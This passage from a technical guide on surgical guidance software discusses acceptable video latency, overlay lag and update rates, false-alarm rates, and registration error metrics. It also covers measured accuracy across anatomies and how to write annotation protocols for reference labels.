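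Nankaku and colleagues concluded that delays of up to 100 ms may be acceptable, although even 70 ms slowed people down. They based this partly on a comparison in which the five senior surgeons, with a 100 ms delay, mostly matched less experienced people who had none. Five people are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and on the rope task the senior surgeons were significantly slower than the laparoscopic surgeons (42.9 against 36.1 seconds).

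The study's design also makes the effect of delay hard to isolate. All participants worked through the delays in increasing order, so practice may have hidden some of the harm, or tiredness may have added to it. Every condition except the one with no delay used video compression, so going from 0 to 70 ms added compression as well as delay.

Two experiments on a robotic surgery simulator led to more generous limits. In *Determination of the latency effects on surgical performance* (2014), 16 medical students did a dissection and a needle exercise with delays from 0 to 1,000 ms, in random order and without knowing which delay they had. Time, movement and errors all rose gradually with delay. All the students judged delays up to 300 ms to be safe, 66% to 75% accepted 400–500 ms, and fewer than 20% accepted 800 ms or more. The paper recommends 200 ms or less as ideal and calls 300 ms suitable.

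In *Impact of delay on telesurgical performance*, Perez, Xu and colleagues (2016) recruited 37 surgeons at three robotics congresses and randomly assigned each a delay between 100 and 1,000 ms. The surgeons did four exercises once without the delay and twice with it. Performance became measurably worse from 300 ms, errors increased from 500 ms, and few surgeons finished the tasks when the delay exceeded 700 ms.

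Practice also complicates this result, because it could have masked a small effect of the delay. The surgeons averaged 207 seconds on their first attempt, without any delay. On their last attempt, those with a 100 ms delay took 156 seconds, evidently because they had become faster by repeating the exercises. Each group was also small, since the 37 surgeons were split across several delays. The experiment is therefore good evidence that delays of 300 ms and above are harmful, but weak evidence that shorter delays are safe.

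The current consensus limit for telesurgery is close to these simulator results. *Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery* (Fong, Raptis and colleagues, 2026) recommends a total delay under 300 ms, and ideally under 200 ms, with little or no jitter and almost no lost data. The recommendation received 92% of the expert panel's vote and the support of the whole jury, whose members had no expertise in remote surgery. The panel rated the evidence as moderate. Asif, Javaid and colleagues argued in a letter, *Latency thresholds in telesurgery* (2026), that claims about telesurgery had gone further than the evidence supported, particularly for networks whose delay varies. They also considered delays under 200 ms ideal and thought 200–320 ms might be manageable.

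### Why the limits differ

Limits of 100 ms and 300 ms can both be reasonable, because the experiments measured different things. With a still target, a surgeon can move, wait for the picture to catch up and move again, but a moving target has already left the place where the surgeon sees it. Nankaku and colleagues review several earlier experiments with still targets, in which delays of 200 to 500 ms were considered acceptable.

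The studies also define delay differently. *Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications* describes delay in the experiment with 16 students as the time from a hand movement to its appearance on the monitor. In the moving-target experiment, the delays were added to the robot's own mechanical lag. Asif and colleagues define latency as the time from the surgeon's command to the robot's action, which excludes the time the picture takes to travel back to the surgeon.

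The limits also depend on what counts as harm. Completion time increased at a delay of 70 ms in one experiment, while students in another still felt safe at 300 ms. A delay that only slows the surgeon may be acceptable in telesurgery, because the patient gains access to a distant specialist. Guidance software used in the same room doesn't offer that benefit, and it doesn't need to delay the main view, since it can show the guidance on a second monitor or draw it over undelayed video. The 300 ms limit is therefore a poor target for such software. If a product must send the surgeon's only view through a computer, 100 ms is a more defensible ceiling, but the manufacturer should still test whether surgeons work more slowly with the product.

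### When the marks lag behind the tissue

If the system draws its marks over undelayed video, surgeons see their hands move at the normal time but the marks lag behind. All three experiments delayed the whole picture, so tissue and instruments stayed in step. Their results therefore can't show how surgeons respond when an outline slides off a duct and catches up a moment later.

The limit has to be based on the speed of the tissue instead. The platform in the experiment by Nankaku and colleagues moved 1 cm at 12 cycles a minute, which gives a top speed of about 13 mm/s if the motion was smooth. A mark shown 100 ms late would trail the tissue by up to 1.3 mm. At 20 mm/s it would trail by 2 mm, a large part of the width of a typical cystic duct. The tissue can move even faster when the surgeon flips the gallbladder over to look behind it. This offset adds to any error the overlay has when nothing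 is moving.

The lag is greatest while the surgeon is moving the tissue and almost disappears when the surgeon holds it still. More delay is therefore acceptable for an outline that prompts the surgeon to stop and look than for one the surgeon follows while dissecting. The software could also hide its marks during fast movement, or estimate how far the tissue has moved since the frame the model analyzed and shift the marks to match. The ImFusion system that NVIDIA describes tracks tissue movement between frames for this kind of purpose. Tracking also takes processing time and can fail when an instrument covers the tissue.

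A second monitor avoids the mismatch between outline and image, because the software can draw each outline on the frame it analysed and show the two together. The whole picture on that monitor is then late, which matters little if the surgeon only glances at it to check the anatomy. But a surgeon who operates from the second monitor faces the hand-eye problem again.

### Why averages mislead

In *TransGHOST*, Nataraj, Sogabe and colleagues (2026) describe software for eye surgery that shows the tissue hidden behind an instrument by copying it from a frame recorded up to 0.4 seconds earlier. They timed it on recordings of cataract operations on dogs. The median delay was 51.7 ms, but 5% of frames took more than 85.5 ms and 1% took more than 101.4 ms. At 30 frames per second, that 1% is 18 frames a minute.

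The team set a target of 100 ms, based on the moving-target experiment and a study of video lag in laparoscopy. The measured delay covers only the time from when a frame enters the software to when the result comes out, and its median is about half the target. Adding the 50 ms that the illustrative budget allows for the camera, capture device and monitor would bring the median to about 102 ms and the 99th percentile to about 151 ms.

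Slow frames would tend to cluster during two-handed work. Aligning the older frame with the current one takes longer when the area to be aligned is larger, and that area is largest when two instruments are far apart in the picture. Alignment took 20.3 ms at the median, 46.3 ms at the 95th percentile and 62.6 ms at worst, while finding the instrument took about 14 ms almost every time. By comparing fewer pixels, the team cut the 99th-percentile delay from 115.4 to 101.4 ms with almost no loss of image quality.

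Even a 99th percentile can be unreliable. The validation set had 178 samples, so if the team timed each one once, the figure depends on the slowest two. The test computer was also running nothing else. The team did wait for the graphics processor to finish before stopping the clock, a precaution that simpler tests omit. Without it, the timer can stop while the calculation is still running, because graphics processors work in the background.

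Other software on the same computer can cause much longer delays. Sinha and colleagues at NVIDIA ran five image-recognition models 50,000 times each while other programs wrote files and used memory. One model had a median time of 0.83 ms but a jitter of 98 ms, so at least one run took more than a hundred times as long as usual. One such run adds only 0.002 ms to the average of 50,000. The team then let the graphics processor manage the whole loop without waiting for the main processor. In a test with a 60 Hz camera and a monitor, this cut the jitter from 4.83 to 0.66 ms.

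Short tests can miss problems that build up over time. Rodgers and colleagues timed 301 consecutive frames, which cover less than 12 seconds. Some object-tracking models store more information as a video goes on, so they may slow down or run out of memory late in a long operation.

A timing requirement should therefore give a high percentile, an absolute maximum and the test conditions. For the invented gallbladder overlay, the requirement might be that 99% of outlines are less than 100 ms old when they appear, and that the system removes any outline once it is 200 ms old. The manufacturer would test this over full-length operations, on the computer the hospital will use, with its other software running.

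### How often the guidance must update

Analysing fewer frames per second saves computing power, and a poorly chosen test can make it look harmless. Ozbulak, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More?*, studied this with SAM2, a general-purpose model that receives an outline of an object in the first frame and follows it through the video. They used 15 segments from six recorded gallbladder removals and had the model follow the gallbladder, the liver and a grasping instrument at 1, 10, 15, 20 and 25 frames per second. (They later retitled the paper *Revisiting the Evaluation Bias Introduced by Frame Sampling Strategies in Surgical Video Segmentation Using SAM2*.)

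The team first scored only the frames that the model had analysed, and 1 frame per second usually scored higher than 25. When the team scored just the first frame of each second at every setting, the frame rates scored about the same. Finally, it scored all 25 frames in each second and kept the last outline in place until the model produced a new one, as a live display would. The results for one segment, given as IoU percentages, show how much the scoring method matters.

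| Object | Analysed frames only, 1 per second | Analysed frames only, 25 per second | Every frame, 1 update per second | Every frame, 10 updates per second | Every frame, 25 updates per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 98.0 | 97.6 | 83.6 | 95.7 | 97.6 |
| Gallbladder | 95.1 | 93.7 | 56.3 | 85.6 | 93.7 |
| Grasper | 96.2 | 94.3 | 29.8 | 77.3 | 94.3 |

With one update per second, the same outlines of the grasper score 96.2 by one method and 29.8 by the other. The first score is higher because that method leaves out the frames in which the grasper has moved away from its outline. At ten updates per second, the liver's score drops by only about two points because the liver hardly moves, while the grasper's drops by 17. A duct that the surgeon is pulling with a grasper moves with the instrument, so developers should choose the update rate for the fastest-moving structure they mark.

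The published table of grasper results contains some errors. At 25 updates a second, the two methods should give identical scores because every frame has a new outline, but they differ in several rows, and one row appears to be in reverse order. These errors don't undermine the general pattern, because it also holds for the gallbladder and liver. A more important limitation is that the live-style test assumes each outline appears instantly. A real system takes time to produce each outline, which would lower the scores further for anything that moves.

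Ozbulak and colleagues also showed surgeons, nurses and engineers pairs of videos with different update rates. Nobody preferred the lower rate in any pair, and most described the slower overlays as "choppy" and out of sync. When the rates were close, people tended to say either was fine. The survey measured what people preferred, which may differ from what they need to make a correct decision.

### Flicker, dropped frames and frozen pictures

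An outline flickers when the model's score hovers around the threshold. If the threshold is 0.50 and the score for a duct goes from 0.51 to 0.49 and back, the outline appears, vanishes and reappears although the picture has barely changed. One remedy is to use two thresholds, so that the outline appears at 0.60 but disappears only below 0.40. This stops the flicker, but it also keeps a wrong outline on screen longer.

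The other common remedy is averaging, which adds delay. If the software draws an outline at its average position over the last five frames, the outline of steadily moving tissue appears where the tissue was two frames earlier. At 25 frames per second, that is a delay of 80 ms, which puts the outline 1.6 mm behind tissue moving at 20 mm/s. Measuring the model's processing time won't reveal this delay, because averaging doesn't slow the model.

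Skipping frames is sometimes better than analysing every one. Suppose frames arrive every 40 ms and the model needs 50 ms for each. If the software analyses every frame, it falls another 10 ms behind with each one, and after ten seconds of video its guidance is 2.5 seconds old. Software that skips to the newest frame loses some updates but keeps the delay roughly constant. Developers should report how many frames the system skips and the longest gap between updates, because missing 20 frames in a row is much worse than missing 20 scattered over a minute.

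Freezing is more dangerous because the surgeon may not notice it. If the tissue is still, an outline from ten seconds ago may seem to fit. To guard against this, the software can attach the capture time to every outline and remove outlines that are too old. A separate program should do the check, since a crashed program can't report its own failure. If the surgeon's only view passes through the guidance computer, a crash could freeze the entire picture, so the system needs a direct route from the camera to the monitor that works without the computer.

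A lost connection can matter more than delay. In the Brazilian telesurgery series, the surgeons saw no video freezes and rated the delay as barely noticeable. But in the first of the five cases, a cable came loose and the robot stopped receiving commands, so the bedside surgeon took over.

### False alarms per minute

An error rate that sounds low for single frames can be intolerable on live video. If a detector wrongly reports a hazard in 1% of frames, then at 25 frames per second it makes:

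0.01 × 25 × 60 = 15 false detections a minute

Over half an hour of dissection that comes to 450. The requirement sheet for the invented overlay allows two needless marks per operation.

Developers can require the detector to report the hazard in several frames in a row before the system shows a warning. Requiring five frames adds at least 160 ms of delay, because the fifth frame comes four frame intervals after the first. If errors in different frames were independent, the chance of five false detections in a row would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, so a false alarm would occur about once in 12 years of continuous video.

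Errors tend to persist across frames, because frames 40 ms apart are nearly identical. A fold of fat that resembles a duct in one frame will probably resemble it in the next four. Suppose the false detections come in runs of 50 frames, each lasting two seconds. The detector is still wrong in 1% of frames, but the errors now form one run about every three minutes, or nine in half an hour. The five-frame rule removes isolated errors but not these runs, which last long enough for a surgeon to notice.

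Requiring five detections in a row also delays correct warnings by more than 160 ms if the detector sometimes misses. A detector that finds a real hazard in 90% of frames, independently each time, needs about seven frames on average to get five detections in a row, compared with about one for a single detection, so the extra wait averages around 230 ms. Requiring detections in any four of the last five frames would shorten the wait but let more false alarms through.

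If the processing chain takes 100 ms and the five-frame rule adds 160 ms, an instrument moving at 20 mm/s travels 5.2 mm before the warning appears. This 260 ms delay may be short enough for a warning that the dissection is heading towards the main bile duct, but it is too long for one meant to stop the scissors as they close. Developers should therefore measure false alarms per operation and the delay of correct warnings in the same test, using complete recordings with all the smoothing switched on.

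## Measuring how far an overlay is from the real anatomy

An overlay can be in the wrong place even when nothing is moving and the system adds no delay. The likely error depends on where the overlay comes from. When an AI model outlines a duct in the current video frame, the error is usually in the boundary, which may be too narrow or bulge over neighbouring tissue. When software lays a 3D model from a CT or MRI scan over the patient, the shape can be right while the whole model sits 10 mm to one side. Surgeons have a fair chance of noticing a bad outline because the real edge is in the picture, but they are much less likely to notice that a tumour drawn inside the liver is misplaced, because they can't see the real one.

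### Boundary errors in millimetres

IoU is a poor guide to distance because it depends on the size of the structure. Suppose an outline sits 1 mm too far to the left. For a duct 3 mm wide, the IoU is 0.50, because the two regions share 2 mm of a combined 4 mm width. For a square area of liver 100 mm wide, the same error gives an IoU of 0.98. An otherwise perfect liver outline with one bulge 20 mm long and 10 mm deep would also score 0.98, but a surgeon dissecting beside that bulge would be relying on an outline that is wrong by 10 mm there.

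Boundary-distance measures avoid this problem. For every point on the predicted outline, the software finds the nearest point on the reference outline, then does the same in reverse. The average of these distances is the mean boundary distance, and the largest is the Hausdorff distance. For the liver outline with the bulge, the average is under 1 mm but the Hausdorff distance is 10 mm. One stray pixel can determine the Hausdorff distance, so many researchers report the 95th percentile instead. *Depth-Augmented and FE-Free 3D–2D Liver Registration for Laparoscopic Liver AR* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a Hausdorff distance to fit a liver model to the contours in laparoscopic video, because this measure is sensitive to how well the boundaries line up.

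For a safety requirement, developers should measure the error at the edge that faces the dissection and record its direction. An outline of the main bile duct that is 2 mm too narrow leaves part of the duct unmarked, whereas the same error in the other direction only reduces the surgeon's working space.

Video gives distances in pixels, and the number of millimetres per pixel depends on the camera's distance from the tissue. Ten pixels span twice as many millimetres of tissue at 10 cm as at 5 cm. Engineers therefore need a depth measurement, or an object of known size in view, to convert pixels to millimetres. Even then, the result is only a distance across the picture and excludes any error in depth. *Accuracy of Video Optical See-Through Augmented Reality Surgical System (VOSTARS)* reports a mean error of 1.64 mm in tests on phantoms (physical models) of a headset that shows where to open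 the skull. The paper notes that this figure comes from pixels and isn't equivalent to an error in three dimensions.

Nearest-point distances also don't show whether an overlay has slid along the body's surface. In *Markerless Augmented Reality Registration for Surgical Guidance* (2025), researchers traced points on a virtual model and the patient's skin in seven trials on feet, ears and lower legs. The median distance between the two surfaces was 3.9 mm. But a model of a lower leg could slide 10 mm along the shin and still lie close to the skin almost everywhere. To detect that, the researchers would have to compare the positions of the same anatomical point on the model and the patient.

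### How registration works

Registration is the calculation that lines up a scan with the patient. In an operation on bone it usually goes like this:

1. The team scans the patient, and the software builds a three-dimensional model from the scan.
2. The team fixes a small frame with reflective balls to the bone, or to the clamp that holds the head. A tracking camera follows this reference frame, so the system can tell when the patient moves.
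3. Someone identifies several points in the scan, such as markers screwed into the bone, and touches the same points on the patient with a tracked pointer.
4. The software calculates the rotation and shift that bring the two sets of points as close together as possible, by minimising the sum of the squared distances between them.
5. From then on, the camera tracks both the instrument and the reference frame, and the software shows the instrument's tip in the scan.

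Surface matching replaces the separate points with a trace of the skin or bone, which the software fits to the same surface in the scan. A third method is to scan the patient on the operating table together with markers that both the scanner and the tracking camera can detect. Kim and Kim (2026), in *A Dual-Modal Hybrid Marker for Automatic Registration and Coordinate Hand-Over*, built a frame with such markers, which the team removes once the software has transferred the alignment to a separate reference frame.

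Kim and Kim also compared picking markers by hand with having software find them. Ten people located the same five markers five times in each of three scans of a plastic spine. The mean error was 1.57 mm by hand and 0.54 mm with software. But the test points were on the frame, so neither figure measures accuracy at a vertebra.

A liver or kidney has no bone to hold the markers, so software matches the organ's visible surface or contours instead. In *LapaTrack-3D*, Song, Jakir and colleagues (2026) start with a slow, careful alignment and then switch to fast tracking. Their tracker handles 13 frames a second, but it treats the organ as rigid and does not account for blood or fog. They say no method that allows for deformation runs in real time yet. Zhang and colleagues' software allows for it but takes two to three seconds per frame.

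### Why a good fit can hide a bad alignment

Engineers call any marker or landmark used for registration a fiducial, and they distinguish three errors:

- Fiducial localisation error (FLE) is the distance between a marker's true position and its measured position.
- Fiducial registration error (FRE) is the distance that remains between matching markers after the software has lined them up.
- Target registration error (TRE) is the distance between where the system places a point and where that point really is. The point must be one that the registration didn't use, such as a tumour.

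The surgeon needs to know the TRE, but navigation systems typically display some version of the FRE, which they can calculate on the spot. In *Fiducial registration error and target registration error are uncorrelated*, Fitzpatrick (2009) used an approximate proof and computer simulations to show that, for a given system, a patient's FRE carries no information about that patient's TRE. He advised surgeons to stop using FRE to judge a registration.

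The software picks whichever alignment makes the FRE smallest, so the FRE can be small even when the overlay is wrong. If four stickers have all slid 3 mm in the same direction with the skin, they will still fit the scan perfectly, but the model will be 3 mm off. The proof assumes ordinary random errors in locating the markers, so a very high FRE is still worth investigating. It may mean that someone touched two markers in the wrong order.

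Fitzpatrick and West (1998) derived an approximation for the TRE, which MPHY0026's *Registration Metrics*, a University College London course page, sets out along with the matching formula for the FRE:

TRE² ≈ (FLE² / *N*) × [1 + ⅓(*d*₁²/*f*₁² + *d*₂²/*f*₂² + *d*₃²/*f*₃²)]

FRE² = (1 − 2/*N*) × FLE²

All the errors are root-mean-square (RMS) values, meaning the square root of the average squared distance. *N* is the number of markers. The set of markers has three principal axes through its centre. For each axis, *d* is the target's distance from the axis and *f* is the markers' RMS distance from it. In the square brackets, the 1 accounts for error in the model's overall shift, and the rest accounts for error in its rotation, which moves a target more the farther it is from the axes.

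Take four markers, a localisation error of 1 mm, and a target two marker-spreads away on every axis. Each *d*²/*f*² is then 4, so:

TRE² ≈ (1/4) × [1 + ⅓(4 + 4 + 4)] = 1.25

The target registration error (TRE) is about 1.1 mm, compared with 0.5 mm at the centre of the markers. The fiducial registration error (FRE) is the same in both places because its formula doesn't include the target.

| Markers | FRE | TRE at the centre | TRE two spreads away | TRE four spreads away |
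|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7 mm | 0.5 mm | 1.1 mm | 2.1 mm |
| 10 | 0.9 mm | 0.3 mm | 0.7 mm | 1.3 mm |

Adding six markers worsens the number on the screen but improves the guidance. Fitzpatrick and West also found that registration is generally least accurate near the markers that line up most closely. A marker far from the others strongly affects the fit, so it lines up well, but any error in locating it shifts that end of the model.

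*SurgNavAR* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in tests of a headset. One type of printed tracking marker gave an FRE of 1.5 mm and a TRE of 3.0 mm, while another gave a higher FRE of 2.2 mm but a lower TRE of 2.1 mm. A manufacturer that used FRE as its measure of accuracy would have chosen the first marker, despite its higher TRE.

The effect of distance on target registration error (TRE) is well documented in patients and models. In *Image-to-Patient Registration in Computer-Assisted Surgery of Head and Neck*, Taleb, Guigou and colleagues (2023) describe a system that used markers on a mouthpiece attached to the upper teeth and had a TRE of 1.5 mm at the front of the skull and 3.26 mm at the side. For long spinal operations, Kim and Kim cite advice to register again from a closer reference frame when the screws span more than 11 vertebrae.

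### Other errors between the scan and the surgeon's eye

The scan used for registration has its own errors. Slices 3 mm apart can leave the edge of a small structure uncertain by more than a millimetre. *Intraoperative Computed Tomography, Ultrasound, and Augmented Reality* reports that MRI also distorts shapes slightly, which makes it harder to combine with CT.

The tracking camera may be accurate to a fraction of a millimetre, but it locates the reflective balls on an instrument's handle, not the tip. The software calculates the tip's position as if the shaft were rigid. If a 200 mm instrument bends by one degree at the handle, its tip is 3.5 mm from where the screen shows it. Even with a straight instrument, *SurgNavAR* reports an error of about 1 mm in calibrating the tip. Taleb and colleagues describe a larger tracking attachment that made a pointer so awkward to hold that the error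 at the tip rose by 0.37 mm.

An overlay on video also depends on camera calibration, which measures how the lens distorts the image and which way the camera points relative to its tracking markers. A one-degree error in the camera's measured direction shifts the overlay by 1.7 mm on tissue 100 mm away.

Depth is harder to measure and to see. When researchers have only a flat image, they often use a projective TRE, the distance from the true point to the line of sight through the drawn point. A tumour drawn 20 mm too deep along that line has a projective error of zero. The surgeon may also misjudge the depth of a correctly drawn tumour, because a coloured shape overlaid on the liver can appear to lie on its surface.

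Engineers can combine these errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares (root sum of squares). The figures below are an invented example for a navigated spinal screw.

| Source | RMS error |
|---|---|
| Locating the target in the scan | 0.5 mm |
| Registration, at the target | 1.1 mm |
| Tracking camera | 0.3 mm |
| Calibration of the instrument's tip | 1.0 mm |
| Movement of the vertebra relative to the reference frame | 1.5 mm |
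| Combined | 2.2 mm |

Adding the errors directly would give 4.4 mm, which is too high because independent errors partly cancel. The largest errors dominate the total, so halving the vertebra's movement would reduce it to 1.8 mm, while halving the tracking error would change it by about 0.02 mm. The total is a typical error, not a maximum. If the errors follow a normal distribution and are equal in all directions, one case in 20 will be off by more than 3.5 mm.

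The method works only if the errors are independent and aren't consistently in the same direction. If a bent pointer reads 2 mm too far left and the tissue has sagged 3 mm to the right, the gap is 5 mm, not the 3.6 mm the formula gives. Soft tissue often moves in a consistent direction, since gravity and the gas that inflates the abdomen act on every patient. Engineers should correct for such shifts or add them in full. They should also avoid counting an error twice, because a TRE measured with a tracked pointer already includes the tracking and calibration errors.

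### Accuracy in bone and in soft organs

Laboratory tests tend to understate a system's error. Taleb and colleagues give two comparisons in which the TRE rose from 0.69 to 1.19 mm and from 0.8 to 1.97 mm between tests on a plastic head or a cadaver and tests on patients. The table below therefore includes only measurements in patients. The skull results come from *Automatic Image Registration Provides Superior Accuracy Compared with Surface Matching* (2024), in which Frisk, Jensdottir and colleagues put four tiny screws in each patient's skull as targets. The sinus results come from UTHealth Houston's *Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2024), in which a surgeon estimated the error from snapshots and the team separately calculated it from the system's logs.

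| Anatomy | Alignment method | Error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spine, 39 patients | Scan on the operating table | 1.2 mm | Earlier study cited by Kim and Kim |
| Spine, same patients | Surface matching | 1.9 mm | Same study |
| Skull, 22 patients | Scan on the operating table | 1.0 mm | Frisk and colleagues |
| Skull, same patients | Surface matching on the face | 6.6 mm | Frisk and colleagues |
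| Sinuses | Routine navigation | Under 1 mm in 80% of measurements | UTHealth Houston |
| Liver, 18 operations | By hand | 10.9 mm | *Deep learning in real-time image-guided surgery* |
| Liver, same series | Semi-automatic | 13.9 mm | *Deep learning in real-time image-guided surgery* |
| Liver, 4 patients | Contours and estimated depth | 14.7 mm | Zhang and colleagues |

The error can be large even for bone, as the 6.6 mm for the skull shows. The software matched the patient's face to an MRI scan, but skin shifts when the head turns, and the face is far from an operation at the back of the head. Every patient who lay face down had an error of at least 5 mm. When the team repeated the match in 14 patients using the skin surface from a scan taken on the operating table, the error fell by 2.8 mm on average.

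A needle can also miss its target by more than the registration error. *Launching Stealth AutoGuideTM robot for stereotactic biopsy procedures in a neurosurgical centre* reports 51 robot-guided brain biopsies with a registration error of 1.25 mm. The needle ended a median of 2.2 mm from its target, and in a quarter of patients it was at least 3.5 mm away. The team located the needle's path from air bubbles on a scan about two hours later, which may have inflated the measured distances.

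Headsets perform about as well as ordinary navigation screens on average, but the evidence is weak. In *Augmented Reality in Navigated Surgery*, Nicolai, Tabernée Heijtmeijer and colleagues (2026) found a weighted mean error of 2.58 mm (range 0.8 to 13.0 mm) across 27 studies with 186 patients. They rated all but two of those studies as very low certainty.

The liver results are much worse, with an average error of 14.7 mm across four patients. Three had errors between 7.8 and 10.1 mm, while the fourth, whose liver had twisted and was mostly out of view, had an error of 31.5 mm. Researchers had drawn the contours by hand, which removed one source of error that a working system would have. The average error was still lower than the 24.4 mm from aligning the model by hand in the same patients.

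Zhang and colleagues argue that a good fit at the liver's surface doesn't ensure a small error at the tumour. This is plausible, because the surface gives little information about how the inside has moved. But their own test is weak evidence for it, because the average error only varied between 14.73 and 14.77 mm across five ways of carrying the surface's deformation inwards to the tumour.

Aligning the overlay is difficult partly because the camera sees only a small piece of a smooth organ, and that piece may fit several places on the model. *Landmark-Free and Scale-Blind Multi-View Registration* (Feng, Loza-Galindo and colleagues, 2026) combines three views and chooses among several candidate alignments. On artificial data, this raised the share of alignments that met the paper's strict criteria from 38% to 77%, but nearly a quarter still failed even though the data included no blood or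 smoke.

Published figures for the kidney often don't give the overlay's error as a distance. *Deep learning in real-time image-guided surgery* describes an overlay with an IoU of 0.86 for the kidney and a rotation error of up to 5 degrees. A 5-degree rotation would move the end of a kidney, some 50 mm from its centre, by about 4 mm, not counting any error in position. NVIDIA's account of the ImFusion system, in which someone places the CT model by hand before tracking starts, gives the system's speed but no error in millimetres.

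Guidance with an error of several millimetres can still be more accurate than current practice. In *Marker-free deformable registration and fusion for augmented reality-guided positive margin localization* (2026), participants used tissue specimens to find the spot where a surgeon had left tumour behind. With an overlay, their median error was 5.7 mm on the scalp and 6.6 mm on the cheek. This was 70% lower than with the usual method, which implies that the usual method's error was roughly 20 mm.

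### Where the 2 mm limit comes from

Papers on navigation often treat 2 mm as the limit of acceptable error. Taleb and colleagues give this limit for stereotactic procedures, in which a surgeon guides a needle or electrode to a point deep in the brain, and describe it as an accepted convention. The limit depends on the procedure, and they give 0.5 mm for cochlear implants and 0.02 to 0.1 mm for cataract surgery.

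The cochlear limit has to be tighter than the limit for a brain biopsy because the surgeon drills through a gap that averages 4.7 mm in width, with the facial nerve on one side. A 2 mm drill in the middle of the gap leaves 1.35 mm on each side. If the errors are normally distributed and equal in all directions, the drill would hit the nerve in about 12% of operations at an RMS error of 2 mm, about 1% at 1 mm, and roughly one in a million at 0.5 mm.

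Developers can work out the largest acceptable error for other operations in the same way. They start with the distance from the planned path to the structure at risk, then subtract half the width of the tool and the thickness of any tissue the surgeon wants to leave untouched. The error has to stay below the remainder in nearly all patients, so developers should compare the remainder with a high percentile of the TRE, not the mean. If a surgeon plans to remove 10 mm of healthy liver around a tumour, an overlay with an average error of 14.7 mm could put the cut through the tumour. The overlay might still help the surgeon decide where to start looking with ultrasound.

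In gallbladder removal, the cystic duct joins the main duct close to where the surgeon is working. A scan-based model with a 10 mm error could easily put one duct's label on the other, which is the mistake the guidance is supposed to prevent. An outline drawn from the live image is a better choice, although it can only show ducts in view.

Published limits also warrant some scepticism. Nicolai and colleagues found 15 studies that stated a clinically acceptable error, and all 15 met their own limits. Either headsets are accurate enough for all these operations, or teams tend to choose limits they can meet and publish the results that meet them. None of the studies outside neurosurgery, orthopaedics, and jaw and face surgery had set a limit.

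### Checking landmarks during the operation

The surgeon can't measure the TRE at a hidden tumour. *Estimating FLEimage distributions of manual fiducial localization in CT images* explains that it can be measured directly only at known markers or anatomical points. The surgeon can instead do a landmark check, which means touching a recognisable point, such as a bony ridge, with the tracked pointer and looking at where the screen shows the tip. Any gap between the tip's real and displayed positions is the error at that point.

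An overlay can pass a landmark check and still be far off at the surgical target. Frisk and colleagues checked every surface match against anatomical landmarks before accepting it, yet the error at the screws averaged 6.6 mm and reached 12.4 mm. The landmarks should therefore be close to the target and on different sides of it, because a rotation error can be zero at one point and large at another. They also shouldn't be points used for registration, because the software has already aligned the overlay to those.

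Overlay error should be checked throughout the operation because it can grow after the initial registration. In the skull study, the error was 1.0 mm after registration with a scan on the operating table. It rose to 2.9 mm after the team placed the sterile drapes and replaced the reference frame, and to 4.1 mm by the end of the operation. The paper's abstract reports no significant decline in accuracy during surgery, but its results section reports a clear difference between the first and last measurements.

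In one patient, the error rose by 21 mm after draping, probably because someone had remounted the reference frame incorrectly. That patient accounts for about half of the average rise at that stage. The team noticed the error and stopped using navigation. A shift of 3 or 4 mm would be much easier to miss, so the surgeon should repeat the check after draping, after any knock to the frame, and before each step that can't be undone.

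In the sinus study, senior surgeons achieved lower errors than trainees, but its lead researcher, Martin Citardi, said that the least experienced person in the room often does the registration. He also said that surgeons tend to overestimate their accuracy, although the gap between estimated and calculated errors in this study was small enough to be due to chance.

Soft organs have few fixed points to touch. The surgeon can compare the overlay with the organ's visible edge, but Feng and colleagues found that a model can match the outline in the picture even when its depth is flattened or reversed. They exposed such errors by testing each alignment in camera views that the software hadn't used to calculate it. A surgeon can run a similar check by moving the camera to see whether the overlay still fits. The researchers' software also flags the result as unreliable when the candidate alignments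 disagree widely. For a tumour inside the liver, ultrasound during the operation is a more direct check because it shows where the tumour is now.

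## Making reference labels with human annotators

Engineers can check a navigation system against a screw whose position they know. Software that outlines anatomy on video rarely has a known correct answer to compare with, so its reference standard is usually a set of labels made by surgeons. Errors in those labels distort every later result, because they lower a model's score where it is right and the surgeons were wrong, and raise it where its output matches their mistakes.

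### Definitions, frames and annotators

Labelling starts with a written protocol for what annotators should mark and how. Mascagni and colleagues advise developers to settle the purpose of the labels first and to publish the protocol so that others can judge the labels. They also cite consensus recommendations from SAGES, which organise labels in a hierarchy, from whole phases of an operation down to single actions. The recommendations include a fixed vocabulary and a record of whether tissue is normal or altered, for example by inflammation. Developers need that record to report accuracy separately for inflamed gallbladders.

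Precise definitions are hard to write. A common scoring system for the critical view of safety (CVS) gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of the three criteria. *Surgical quality assessment of critical view of safety in 283 laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Grüter, Daams and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which a fully cleared hepatocystic triangle scores 2 and a view of "somewhat less than the whole triangle" scores 1. Two surgeons could easily give the same view different scores. The annotators of *Cholec80-CVS*, a public dataset, wrote extra rules for the same system and labelled a criterion only if it stayed visible for at least three seconds.

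The protocol also needs a rule for hidden structures. *Deep learning-assisted near-real-time identification of the inferior mesenteric artery and vein* gives one for two vessels that surgeons divide during rectal surgery. If an instrument or a thin layer of fat covered part of a vessel, the annotators filled in the edge from the visible walls and neighbouring frames. If a vessel was completely covered and they couldn't identify it, they dropped the frame. Dropping these frames keeps guesses out of the labels, but a test on the remaining frames can't show what the model does when the vessel is completely hidden. The annotators also traced the artery backwards from the moment the surgeon divided it, which gave them evidence about its identity that a live system wouldn't have.

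Teams can test an annotation protocol before they rely on it. For *Action classification for endoscopic pituitary adenoma resection*, researchers gave their guide to someone with little experience of annotating such operations. They measured how well the new labels agreed with the existing ones, then revised the guide or the categories where the labels differed.

The choice of frames can make a test much easier than the operation. Owen, Grammatikopoulou and colleagues took the images for *Detection of critical structures in laparoscopic cholecystectomy using label relaxation and self-supervision* from a window of about 40 seconds near the point where the surgeon achieves the critical view of safety, when the duct and artery are clearest. An overlay used from the start of dissection needs labelled frames from the whole dissection, including the smoky and bloody parts. Annotators should also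 see the frames in sequence, because Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* that labels inconsistent from frame to frame can give misleading scores even when the model is right.

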